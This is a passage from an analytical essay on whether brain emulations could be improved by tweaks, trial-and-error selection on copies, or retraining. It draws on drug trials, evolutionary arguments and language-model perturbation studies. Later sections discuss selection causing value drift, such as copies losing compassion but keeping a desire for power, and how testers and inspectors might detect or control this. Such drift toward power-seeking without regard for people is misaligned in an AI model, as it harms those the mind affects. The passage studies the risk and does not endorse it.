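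Until somebody does these experiments, Hanson has the stronger argument about how much anyone knows. Byrnes's examples of slow, strange cellular machinery support his point about implementation details. Even if the 9-kilobyte guess were correct, the change might not be easy to understand, because a short description can still be hard to decipher. Smigrodzki's view is also less useful to the owner of an existing emulation than it seems. A few good principles might help someone grow a better mind from the start, but an adult emulation's cortex has already stored everything it knows using the old principles.

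Hanson's comparison of brains to spaghetti code, which is badly organized, doesn't quite fit with *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which describes brains as unusually well organized. Either description would make a brain hard to change, but the potential gains differ. Reorganizing bad code can produce large improvements, whereas if evolution has already organized the brain well, there may be less to improve even once someone understands its design.

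### Surviving damage

Brains are less delicate than the arithmetic of dependencies suggests. Hanson claims on Overcoming Bias that they are much more robust to local damage than software is, perhaps because they contain more redundancy, though he gives no data. To treat severe epilepsy in children, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, usually with a weak hand and the loss of half their field of vision. Age matters a great deal, since an adult can lose the ability to speak after a stroke that destroys a small part of the left hemisphere.

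A brain can tolerate damage without being easy to improve. A long novel still makes sense with a page missing, but replacing that page with random words would almost never improve the book. The children who recover do so because their remaining hemisphere takes over work it could already do or could learn to do, and they seldom end up cleverer than they would have been with two healthy hemispheres.

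Robustness may also hide improvements. If other circuits compensate for a change, they can cancel its effect whether it was good or bad, so an experimenter will see little difference. Robustness does make experiments safer, which would help anyone searching by trial and error. But doctors tend to notice damage in extreme cases, and faults too subtle for them to notice might still hurt an emulation that worked on hard problems. So the surgical evidence suggests that not every alteration would wreck an emulation, but it gives no reason to expect that many would make it smarter.

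### Why selection has not already made the change

Evolution gives a more general reason to doubt that simple improvements remain. If a small genetic change made people much smarter with no drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have had it and passed it on. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this into a test for any proposed enhancement, the evolutionary optimality challenge: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Enhancement means improving on a design that already works, and they note that medicine often fails even at repair, when doctors know what a healthy body should do.

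*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) argues that a proposed enhancement can still meet the challenge if conditions have changed since the brain evolved, if people want something that selection did not favor, or if evolution had no way to produce the change. It adds that improving on evolution becomes more plausible as technology advances. All three exceptions apply more strongly to emulations than to people, though not all to the same degree.

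The human brain evolved under limits that don't apply to an emulation. It makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and a longer childhood would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers. An emulation's owner could accept changes that would have starved an ancestor, such as adding neurons. Computing power still costs money, but a firm can pay for it out of what the extra ability earns.

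The demands on the mind have changed as well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might gain in mathematics and reading by giving up some capacity for smell, navigation or detecting movement. An emulation that spent its life on mathematics could give up much more, because it would face no predators and might have no physical body to control. These trade-offs are probably the best place to look for useful tweaks, but opacity would make the tweaks hard to carry out, because circuits that serve navigation may also serve memory or abstract thought. For example, an owner would want an emulation that never slept, but sleep has other functions besides saving energy, and scientists understand them poorly.

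**An emulation's owner may want traits that evolution did not favor.** Selection favored people who left descendants, but the owner might want someone who is content to spend forty years on protein chemistry. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a mediocre technician who could never design a car might still convert a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. Similarly, turning down an emulation's interest in sex or status might leave it with more time for work, making it more productive without necessarily making it more intelligent. This exception gives no reason to expect easy gains in traits that evolution presumably also favored, such as good memory and sound judgment.

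No animal could have evolved a silicon chip in its head, but an emulation could have a direct link to a calculator or a database. This exception covers only changes that evolution could not have achieved by another route. A higher rate of learning doesn't qualify, because genes already influence how fast synapses change, and selection could have raised that rate if that had helped our ancestors.

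Evolution can also get stuck when the steps towards an improvement are harmful. People with a smaller appendix have a higher risk of appendicitis, so selection may be unable to shrink it away, even if having none would be better. An engineer can skip the harmful steps by making several changes at once. Such combinations might well improve a brain, but not understanding the brain is the greatest handicap when looking for them. With a thousand adjustable settings, there are about 166 million ways to choose three to change.

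Some good changes to the brain may not have had time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, about as long as our species has existed. Selection is therefore good evidence that few large improvements without drawbacks remain, but much weaker evidence that few small ones do. The owner of an emulation who found a small improvement could give it to every copy the same day.

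### What drugs, stimulation and mutations have achieved

Stimulant drugs are the closest thing to a brain tweak that researchers have tried on large numbers of healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in adults who weren't short of sleep. It measured effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people's scores vary, and counted 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

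| Drug | Studies | Average gain | Largest reliable gain on one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28, updating what is held in memory |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43, recall |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | none detected | none detected |

A gain of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Most other results are consistent with a gain this small. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) put modafinil's average effect at 0.10 across 19 placebo-controlled trials. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial on men, found that methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, while modafinil had no measurable effect. *Enhancement stimulants*, a double-blind test of Adderall (mixed amphetamine salts), found no effect on any of its many measures,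 though it was too small to detect effects below medium size. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a much higher figure of 1.4 for methylphenidate from an older meta-analysis, but the newer and larger pool makes that figure hard to believe. Even with it, *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Most of these tests are short and simple, unlike research. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a harder task: choosing items of different weights and values to pack the most value into a knapsack with a weight limit. Each person took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. On the drugs, people were about as likely to find the best answer as on the placebo, but they packed slightly less value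 on average, despite working harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Each move achieved less, apparently because their choices were more random.

The drugs also affected people differently. Those who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those who started below average tended to rise above it. This finding comes from a statistical model of only 40 people, so it needs replicating. If it holds up, similar drugs might impair the emulations that owners would mostly make, which are copies of people already very good at their jobs. Knowing a drug's chemistry was also little help in predicting its effects. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine both raise dopamine activity, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on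 the other. Scores on standard cognitive tests didn't predict who would benefit either.

Electrical stimulation has been no more impressive. The most common form passes a weak current through the scalp. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition, although other reviews have reported small gains on some tasks.

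Genetic changes have done better, at least in mice. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen during learning. The mice remembered objects for longer and did better on several other learning tests. Biologists have since reported dozens of other mutations that improve some kind of learning. So laboratories can find improvements to learning that selection hasn't made, as the exceptions would lead one to expect. But later experiments suggested that the NR2B mice also felt lasting pain more strongly. Caged mice, which have food and no predators, may also never face the situations in which such mutations would do harm. And recognizing an object or remembering an electric shock is much simpler than proving a theorem, so these results may not extend to harder reasoning.

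### The size of one tweak

Drugs may give too low an estimate of what tweaks to an emulation could do. A pill reaches the whole brain and much of the body, and side effects limit the dose. An emulation's owner could adjust one type of receptor in one region, at any strength, without risking damage to a liver or heart. But drugs may also give too high an estimate, because doctors and students use the ones that seemed to help, while most changes an owner might try would have no such evidence behind them. A reasonable starting guess is that a good single tweak gains 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, that many gains come with a loss elsewhere, and that the average untested tweak does nothing or some harm.

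Hanson allows for a much larger total gain. According to the blogger Peter McCluskey's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that fairly quick tweaks could at most double an emulation's IQ before returns diminish. Going from 100 to 200 is a rise of 6.7 standard deviations on the usual scale, to a level that about one person in 77 billion would reach if scores followed a bell curve that far. If gains the size of modafinil's and methylphenidate's carried over to IQ and added up, 32 to 56 of them would produce that rise. On the same assumptions, a thousand useful tweaks, the number in Hanson's account of wages, would raise IQ far beyond 200.

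But the gains may not simply add together. If each tweak gave 90 percent of the benefit of the one before, a first gain of 0.2 standard deviations could never lead to a total of more than 0.2 / (1 − 0.9), or 2 standard deviations. That is about 30 IQ points, which would be valuable but well within the human range. The best evidence that gains do add together comes from human genetics. Researchers have linked intelligence-test scores to hundreds of common DNA variants. Most shift a person's score by a fraction of a point, and their effects seem mostly to add together. However, many of these variants probably act while the brain is growing, and the evidence covers only the range of people who already exist. Nobody has combined enough changes in a single brain to find out whether the gains continue beyond that range.

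## Improving emulations by trial and error on copies

Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anybody knew about genes. The owner of an emulation could likewise try a tweak on a copy and find that it works without knowing why. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose what to vary. The density of 30 types of receptor in each of 10 brain regions, for example, makes 300 settings.
2. Make a thousand copies of the emulation and change the settings of each one at random.
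3. Run the copies for long enough that the changes take effect.
4. Test them all, along with some unaltered copies for comparison.
5. Keep the best, make a thousand copies of it, and start again.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a version that includes education. Thousands or millions of copies each learn by a different method, the best performers become the template for the next generation, and the experimenters delete the rest to free the computers they ran on. The experimenters could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Some of the successes would suit only the person tested, while others would also work in unrelated emulations.

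If a few dozen rounds of trial and error on copies produced a mind far above human level, the third premise of the opacity argument would be false, because nobody would have needed to explain how thought arises.

### Trying variations as evolution did

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon concedes that a brain looks like spaghetti code and was probably not designed to be improved part by part. But Salamon argues that "if evolution can try variations, so can we", and that an owner who finds a version that works can immediately copy it onto all the available hardware. In 2016 one advocate of the idea went further and proposed running evolutionary algorithms, which automatically repeat variation and selection, on uploaded brains, and thought this would probably let uploads set off an intelligence explosion.

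Evolution shows that a process with no understanding can produce human intelligence, but it took an enormous number of trials. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. If each generation had only 10,000 breeding adults, that makes 2.4 billion lives. No owner could afford to run that many emulations. But an owner could select far more efficiently than evolution did, by selecting for test scores alone, whereas most of our ancestors' neighbors who died young died for reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

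Evolution also worked on genes, many of which act while the brain is growing. A scanned adult brain has already grown, so trial and error on its copies can find only changes that help an adult brain. To test a change in how the cortex develops, an owner would have to simulate development from infancy and wait about twenty subjective years for the result.

Selection needs only a way to make changes and a way to score the results. Being able to improve uploads this way therefore doesn't imply understanding intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch, although one critic of the 2016 proposal argued that it probably would. Experimenters would probably start with other primates rather than wait for human emulations, as another critic suggested. If they failed to make emulated monkeys any smarter, that would be early evidence that opacity matters.

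### Do random changes mostly do harm?

According to the advocate, Hanson objects that nearly every change would make a brain worse, because random changes tend to damage brains and nobody understands brains well enough to choose useful ones. The advocate replied that people can function after losing a hemisphere and that electrical stimulation already improves some narrow abilities. Neither point is strong, because a brain that survives damage has not been improved, and the benefits of stimulation are small or absent in most pooled studies.

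The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. According to the advocate, Hanson was not very confident that evolutionary algorithms would fail to make emulations much more intelligent. He mainly doubted that such gains would change em society dramatically. If tweaks came anywhere near the doubling of IQ that Hanson allows for, emulations would become hard to improve only at a level of intelligence that no living person has reached.

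Nobody can yet test the objection on a human emulation, but researchers have tested something similar on artificial neural networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to every weight (connection strength) in language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Hardly any altered copies of the small models did better than the original at a given task, but many copies of the large models did, and on some tasks most did. The method achieved almost nothing with models that had not been trained first.

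That seems to count against the view that random changes to a complex mind nearly always harm it. But the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so the altered copies were specialists. Some of the gains were also shallow. On grade-school math problems, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. They also let the best 50 copies vote on each answer. In one small model, voting raised accuracy from 58.8 to 76.4 percent, while the best single copy reached 67.9 percent.

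In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others. They then picked the best copies and let them vote, as before. On a set of competition math problems, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for an equally large search that altered all the weights. Much of the gain therefore came from having varied answers to choose among, and didn't require any copy to think better. They tested language models of up to 7 billion weights and don't rule out real improvements in larger ones.

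An emulation's owner could give fifty unaltered copies the same problem and take the majority answer. That would make the group more reliable, but the gain would come from copying, which opacity doesn't limit.

Some improvements do survive a stricter test. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search in which researchers made 300 altered copies of each of 18 models, kept each model's 20 highest-scoring copies, and retested those on new problems. For 12 of the models, at least one copy still beat the original, and on average a fifth of the 20 did.

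It is unclear how much of this applies to a brain. A language model learns from all kinds of text and gets little practice at any one kind of test, so small changes can easily improve its performance on one. Gan and Isola also trained a tiny network on a single type of signal until it predicted that type almost perfectly, and random changes then could not improve it. An emulated chemist with twenty years' experience might similarly have little to gain in chemistry from random changes. The results weaken Hanson's objection for small changes and narrow skills, but they provide little evidence about general intelligence.

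### What the best of a thousand copies gains

If the effects of random changes on ability follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one round is

gain = m + r × s × E(N)

Here m is the average effect of a change, which is negative if most changes harm, and s is the standard deviation of the effects. The correlation between test scores and true ability among the copies is r. E(N) is how far the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. *Accurate approximation of the expected value* gives a formula for it:

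E(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

E(N) is about 3.2 for a thousand copies and 4.9 for a million, so making a thousand times as many copies raises it by only about 50%.

Suppose that the average change lowers IQ by 1.5 points, or 0.1 standard deviations of human IQ, and that s is also 1.5 points. Five in six changes would then be harmful. With a perfect test, the best of a thousand copies would still be about 3.4 points better than the original. The average effect matters less than one might expect because the owner keeps only the best copy.

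But a test that works well on people can work badly on copies. Chance accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in people's scores on a good IQ test, which means a typical error of nearly 5 points. That is tolerable when people differ by 15 points, but it is about three times as large as a 1.5-point difference between copies, and r falls to about 0.3. An owner can give each copy a hundred different tests, restoring its saved state before each one so that it never tires or gains from practice. The error in its average score then falls to half a point, and r rises to about 0.95.

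| | Best of 1,000 copies | Best of 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| One test per copy | no gain | 0.7 IQ points |
| A hundred tests per copy | 3.1 IQ points | 5.4 IQ points |

Testing a thousand copies a hundred times each achieves far more than testing a million copies once, at a tenth of the cost.

Experiments on language models show that choosing the best copy with too small a test can overstate its improvement. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports a search in which the best of 1,000 randomly altered copies scored 79.3 percent on the 200 questions used to choose it, against 72.0 for the original. On new questions the scores were 66.1 and 61.5, so part of the apparent gain was luck. On harder problems, the chosen copy gained more than five points on the selection questions but did slightly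 worse than the original on new ones. A search that used earlier results to decide what to try next often matched random search with a fifth as many trials, but it was also better at finding copies that had merely been lucky. In one run, its last eight points of improvement on the selection questions brought no improvement on new ones. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 helped.

An owner could also reduce the harm by making smaller changes. If raising a setting slightly makes an emulation worse, lowering it slightly should usually make it better, unless the setting was already at its best value. So the claim that nearly all changes are harmful can't be true of very small changes to a badly adjusted setting. But evolution may have left few settings badly adjusted, and smaller effects are harder to detect. An effect half as large takes about four times as many tests to find.

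### Many rounds

One round that gains 3 IQ points is no better than a good drug. But the winning copy becomes the starting point for the next round, so twenty rounds at 3.1 points each would add 62 points, enough to take an average person far beyond nearly everyone alive. If each round gained 10 percent less than the one before, twenty rounds would add about 27 points, which would make an average person very bright, and further rounds could never bring the total above 31. Nobody knows how quickly the gains would shrink.

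Embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos partly by their genes, follows the same arithmetic. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes an analysis by Shulman and Bostrom, who expected modest gains from one round of selection and larger ones from several generations of it. A human generation takes decades, but a round of testing on emulations might take weeks. Embryo selection has the advantage that each embryo mixes genes that have already worked in living people, while an emulation's owner would mostly be trying changes that nobody has lived with.

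Owners could also combine changes made to two copies of the same person by averaging the copies' settings, since both have the same neurons in the same places. The result might combine the strengths of both, or it might work worse than either if the changes interfered with each other. Different people's brains don't match neuron for neuron, so an owner couldn't average them synapse by synapse. But a useful change to a receptor throughout the cortex might still work in another person.

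### How many settings a blind search can cover

An owner can adjust a setting by trying a higher and a lower value and keeping whichever works better. Doing this separately for each of 300 settings takes 600 tests, which is practical but misses changes that help only in combination.

Changing all the settings at once doesn't avoid the problem. A small step makes the most progress in one particular direction, which raises some settings and lowers others in the right proportions. In a space of d settings, a random step typically makes only about 1/√d as much progress as a step of the same length in the best direction. For 300 settings that is about 6 percent, and the best of a thousand random steps makes about 19 percent. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If the owner treats each one as a setting, a random step makes about one 13-millionth of the possible progress, and even the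 best of a million steps makes less than one two-millionth. Finding the best direction takes a number of tests roughly proportional to d. Trial and error therefore looks feasible for a few hundred settings that act on whole brain regions, but hopeless for individual synapses.

Researchers used to expect that large language models also had too many parameters (adjustable numbers) to improve by trial and error. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier projects used 10,000 or more variants per round on networks with at most a few million parameters, and that one theoretical analysis found that the difficulty grows with the square of the number of parameters. Yet Qiu and colleagues succeeded with 30 variants per round on models with billions of parameters. In each round they added random noise to every parameter of each copy, scored the copies, and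 moved the original toward the changes that had scored well. On a puzzle that asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, one model's accuracy rose from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best result from standard reinforcement learning on that model.

In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved language models with only two variants per round after they stopped rescaling the scores, though they add that two won't always be enough. A pair of variants is useful only if their scores differ, so finely graded tests of the copies work better than pass-fail tests.

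The arithmetic of dimensions is correct if all the settings matter about equally. But if a task depends almost entirely on a few combinations of settings, random noise tests those combinations about as well as it would if the other settings didn't exist. Language models seem to be like this on some tasks. Cendra and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model reached 91 percent on grade-school math after researchers trained just 13 parameters.

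Thirteen numbers can't contain much knowledge of arithmetic. The model must have had nearly all of that knowledge already, and the training made the model use it. Searching over an emulation's synapses might sharpen existing skills in the same way, so 170 trillion overstates the difficulty. We have much less reason to think that blind search would give an emulation abilities its original never had. Gan and Isola leave open how far random changes can take a model beyond its existing abilities, and their gains leveled off as they used larger models and more copies.

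### What gradient methods change

Designers train most artificial networks using calculus rather than blind search. They work out how a small change to each weight would affect the score, which gives the best direction for adjusting all the weights at once. This direction is called the gradient, and until recently the standard software for simulating detailed neurons couldn't compute it.

In *Jaxley*, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator that can compute gradients. They built a network of 2,000 realistically shaped neurons with a million synapses, and computed the gradient for its 3.2 million parameters in 144 seconds on one chip. Testing each parameter separately would have taken more than two years. They also compared the method with a genetic algorithm, a form of blind search. To fit 19 parameters in a model of one neuron, the two methods needed about the same number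 of rounds, though the genetic algorithm ran ten simulations per round. With 1,390 parameters, the genetic algorithm's error after 500 rounds was about a hundred times larger than the gradient method's after 100. The team also trained a network with about 100,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits with 94.2 percent accuracy.

Gradients can remove the limit on the number of settings, but only for some tasks. Computing a gradient takes 3 to 20 times as much computation as running the simulation, however many settings there are. Deistler and colleagues fitted simulations of at most about one second, though, and describe longer ones as challenging. Training also needs a single score that changes smoothly with the settings, and it can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves. The method might suit recognizing a face or holding a number in mind for half a second. But nobody can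 write a smooth score for good scientific judgment, and a research project lasts millions of seconds. For abilities like that, the owner would have to go back to changing a manageable number of settings and waiting for results, unless improving many one-second skills also improved the slower ones.

### What a round would cost

A detailed simulation of a human brain would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second to run at human speed, almost all of them for synapses. Since most neurons fire only a few times a second, a simulator can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the main limit. The state of all the synapses takes up several petabytes, and an H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. One emulation would therefore need between 10,000 and 40,000 of these chips. Renting 20,000, a middle figure, at $2 an hour each would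 cost $40,000 an hour.

A hundred one-hour tests on each of a thousand variants would then cost $4 billion. Running all the variants at the same time would take 20 million chips, about half the world's stock of AI computing at the end of 2026, according to one forecast. Running them one after another on 20,000 chips would take more than eleven years. The table compares this with other designs, and with a cost per emulation a thousand times lower.

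| One round of testing | At $40,000 an hour | At $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 variants for 100 hours each | $4 billion | $4 million |
| 1,000,000 variants for 100 hours each | $4 trillion | $4 billion |
| 1,000 variants for six months each | $175 billion | $175 million |
| 1,000 variants for 1 hour, the best 100 for 10 hours, the best 10 for 100 hours | $120 million | $120,000 |

The last design uses far less computing time than the others because it drops most variants early. It works only if a variant's performance in the first hour partly predicts its final result.

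Twenty rounds of the first design would cost $80 billion at today's prices and $80 million at the lower ones. A company with a million emulated engineers would gladly pay $80 million to make them all noticeably cleverer. At today's prices no company would have that many, because each would cost $40,000 an hour. Emulations cheap enough to do much of the world's work will also be cheap enough to experiment on, so computing cost limits trial and error mainly in the early years, when emulations are too expensive to matter much to the economy.

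Costs could fall quickly after that. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Hanson as expecting builders to try many ways to cut corners, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He thought they would easily find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude at first, and then progress would slow. This is also trial and error, but the testing is easier because the experimenter can run the altered copy beside the original and check that it behaves the same way. There is no such standard for a copy that is supposed to be smarter than the original.

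### Tests that take months

An hour is enough to test whether an emulation solves puzzles faster, but testing whether it has become a better scientist takes far longer. A copy whose synapses change twice as fast might seem much better after 100 hours, and only months later turn out to have overwritten most of its earlier training.

Short tests can also measure the wrong thing. In the knapsack experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people on stimulants worked harder but chose slightly worse, so a test that scored effort or speed would have made the drugs look helpful. This kind of error lowers r in the formula, and repeating the test can't fix it because every repetition measures the same wrong thing. With the figures used above, a round with a thousand copies would gain nothing if short tests correlated only 0.3 with research ability, however precisely the owner measured the scores.

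Six-month tests would be more informative, but twenty rounds of them take ten subjective years. That is ten calendar years at human speed and less than four days at 1,000 times human speed, so how much the testing slows self-improvement depends heavily on how fast emulations can run. With current hardware they could perhaps run at five times human speed, and the twenty rounds would take two years. A detailed simulation updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and thousands of chips have to exchange results before the next update. At 100 times human speed they would have one microsecond for each update, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return, and buying more chips of the same kind wouldn't shorten that trip.

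An owner might shorten the search by running several lines of it at once and combining the best results. But a line that depends on an earlier round still has to wait for that round to finish.

### Insanity and value drift

A change that makes an emulation cleverer may also change its personality. Salamon warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast." Testers would notice obvious madness, but other changes could be slow or hidden. An emulation might become paranoid only after months of isolation, or gradually stop caring about other people while remaining polite. The second case is value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about as people alter it.

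Values drift faster when changes in them are correlated with test scores. Suppose each winning change shifts some trait, such as compassion, by 0.1 standard deviations. If the shifts are as likely to go up as down, they partly cancel, and after twenty rounds the typical total is 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45 standard deviations. If less compassionate copies score better because they spend less time thinking about others, every shift is downward and the total is 2 standard deviations. Selection for hard work on tests could plausibly have this effect, since caring about other things distracts a copy from the test.

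Testers of emulations would have some tools that psychologists lack. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. An experimenter could offer the same copy a bribe a thousand times, restoring it each time so it never learned the offer was a test. Direct observation would be less useful while emulations remained opaque. Shulman also proposes regularly replacing working copies with fresh ones from a trusted saved state, before experience changes their values. This doesn't help if the alteration has already changed the values of the saved state, because every fresh copy would then have the same mistake.

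To limit value drift, the 2016 advocate of evolutionary algorithms suggested leaving long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation could work out how to reduce the drift in the next. Another suggestion was to stop once the emulations were slightly smarter than any human and have them work on safe AI instead. Both approaches would deliberately slow the search and would require everyone capable of running it to cooperate.

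People who discussed the proposal disagreed about how bad a small drift would be. One feared that a mind might lose its compassion but keep its wish for human company and its desire for power, and that this could be worse than a mind that didn't care about people at all. The advocate replied that a change in how a mind weighs its goals might matter little if it became powerful enough to satisfy nearly all of them. That reply is weaker when the goals conflict, as cruelty and compassion do.

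### Damaged copies

Twenty rounds with a thousand variants each would create 20,000 altered copies. On the assumptions above, about 17,000 of them would be worse off than the original. Most would lose only a point or two of IQ, but IQ doesn't measure how a copy feels, and some might live through months of panic or psychosis during the tests. If emulations are conscious, this would be an experiment on thousands of people that would harm most of them.

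The original person might consent before the copying, but that consent may not bind a copy who wakes up terrified, since medical ethics normally lets a research subject withdraw at any time. Deleting the copy raises the separate question of whether anyone dies. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a case in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening, provided that a recent copy remains, but the deleted copy would still have suffered.

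Experimenters could reduce the harm by stopping a copy at the first sign of distress, which would also save money. They could pause and store failed copies in case someone later learned to repair them. They could also begin with animals, though animals can suffer too. In a review of Hanson, McCluskey raises the possibility that tweaking emulated bonobos might produce minds smarter than humans, in which case starting with animals would be less cautious than it seems.

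People who ran such programs on copies of themselves would be unusual. They would have to accept creating and deleting many damaged versions of themselves, and if early scanning was dangerous, they would also have accepted a high risk of death. Neither choice suggests that they would be especially cautious about value drift.

### Law and competition

Laws could slow trial and error a great deal. If a government gave every altered copy the right to go on running, an owner would have to support each failed copy indefinitely. At $40 an hour, a thousand failed copies running at human speed would cost $350 million a year, many times the $4 million spent on the round that created them. Owners would pay far less if the law let them pause the copies. A ban on altering emulations without a license might slow the search even more, if it could be enforced.

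Competition would push the other way. Shulman argues that once wages had fallen to roughly the cost of running an emulation, a slightly more productive line could outbid the rest for computers, and the others could no longer afford to run. Owners might then adopt an alteration even if it was known to risk insanity or changed values. Countries would face a similar choice. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned risky experiments could within months fall far behind one that allowed them, and Shulman suggests that other countries might abandon their own rules to avoid this.

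Piracy might weaken the incentive to experiment. A company that spent $80 million on a better emulation would have trouble recovering the money if its customers could copy it. Shulman thinks a group of copies loyal to one another could solve this by limiting their own numbers and charging for their work, without relying on the courts. Such groups would also be willing to delete failed copies, so they could experiment faster than emulations who each wanted to survive.

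The same loyalty could make regulation easier to enforce. Shulman imagines rival governments forming joint inspection teams from emulations that each side trusts, and regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state so that nobody could slowly win them over. With enough inspectors, governments could watch every large computer that might be used to test altered minds. They would have to set this up early, because many companies could run such tests. At $40 an hour per copy, an experiment with a thousand copies would need 20,000 of today's chips or their equivalent.

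## Enlarging or retraining an emulation, as is done with artificial networks

Trial and error makes small changes to a finished brain, but AI companies mostly improve their networks by training larger ones for longer on more data. These networks are opaque too, yet they get much better every year. This is the strongest counterexample to the third premise of the opacity argument, that nobody can make a copied mind much smarter without understanding how it thinks.

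The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had gained 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released fourteen months later, scores 150.

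### How engineers improve networks they can't explain

Nobody has to know how a language model reaches a good answer in order to train it. The developer chooses the model's size, the text it will learn from and the rule for adjusting its parameters, which start as random numbers. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program uses the gradient to adjust every parameter so that the right word becomes more likely. The program repeats this for trillions of words. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers to problems whose answers a computer can check, and the program strengthens the tendencies that led to correct ones.

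Epoch AI's scores include some models that differ mainly in one respect, so they give a rough idea of what each method contributes.

| Main change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 98 (Llama 2, 7 billion) | 114 (Llama 2, 70 billion) |
| About seven times as much text | 98 (Llama 2, 7 billion) | 116 (Llama 3, 8 billion) |
| Reinforcement learning on the same base network | 133 (DeepSeek-V3) | 140 (DeepSeek-R1) |

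The scores are uncertain by several points, and Llama 3 had other improvements besides more text. The gains are also expensive. In a report on AI's prospects in 2030, Epoch AI concluded that large advances can come from exponentially larger investments, meaning that developers keep multiplying their inputs.

Engineers understand a great deal about training artificial networks, and much less about the trained networks themselves. They know which settings make training collapse and how performance tends to improve with size, mostly because they have run many experiments on small networks.

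### Why the recipe matters

Before large language models existed, two people in an online discussion of Hanson's views disagreed about whether AI would be easier to improve than emulations. One wrote that hand-coded AI would have "much cleaner source code", because programmers would have to build it from well-understood principles of intelligence. They thought an emulation would be "monstrously complex" and could improve itself only if it had deep knowledge of how intelligence works. The other asked what would count as the AI's source code, since a simple, clean algorithm might produce a model with trillions of parameters. They also asked why such a model would be any easier to improve than an emulated brain.

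The person who asked this question described today's AI almost exactly. Nobody built it from well-understood principles of intelligence, and it improves without them, so the first commenter was wrong on both points. But developers don't have to edit its trillions of parameters to improve it, which counts against the questioner's position. They can change the simple training algorithm, or give it more data and computing power, and run it again. AI does have fairly clean source code, but that code describes how to train the network.

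The owner of an adult emulation has no training program to rerun. The closest equivalent for a brain is a genome, a womb and a childhood, and the scan records only the brain they produced. So the first commenter was probably right that emulations would be harder to improve than AI, but for a different reason. AI developers can make their systems again from scratch, so opacity matters much less to them.

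### Teaching an adult emulation more

Some methods start with a network that is already trained. DeepSeek made R1 by training an existing network further, and the owner of an emulation could likewise give it more schooling. If the emulation's update rules work, it will learn from lessons and practice as people do, without anyone needing to know which synapses change.

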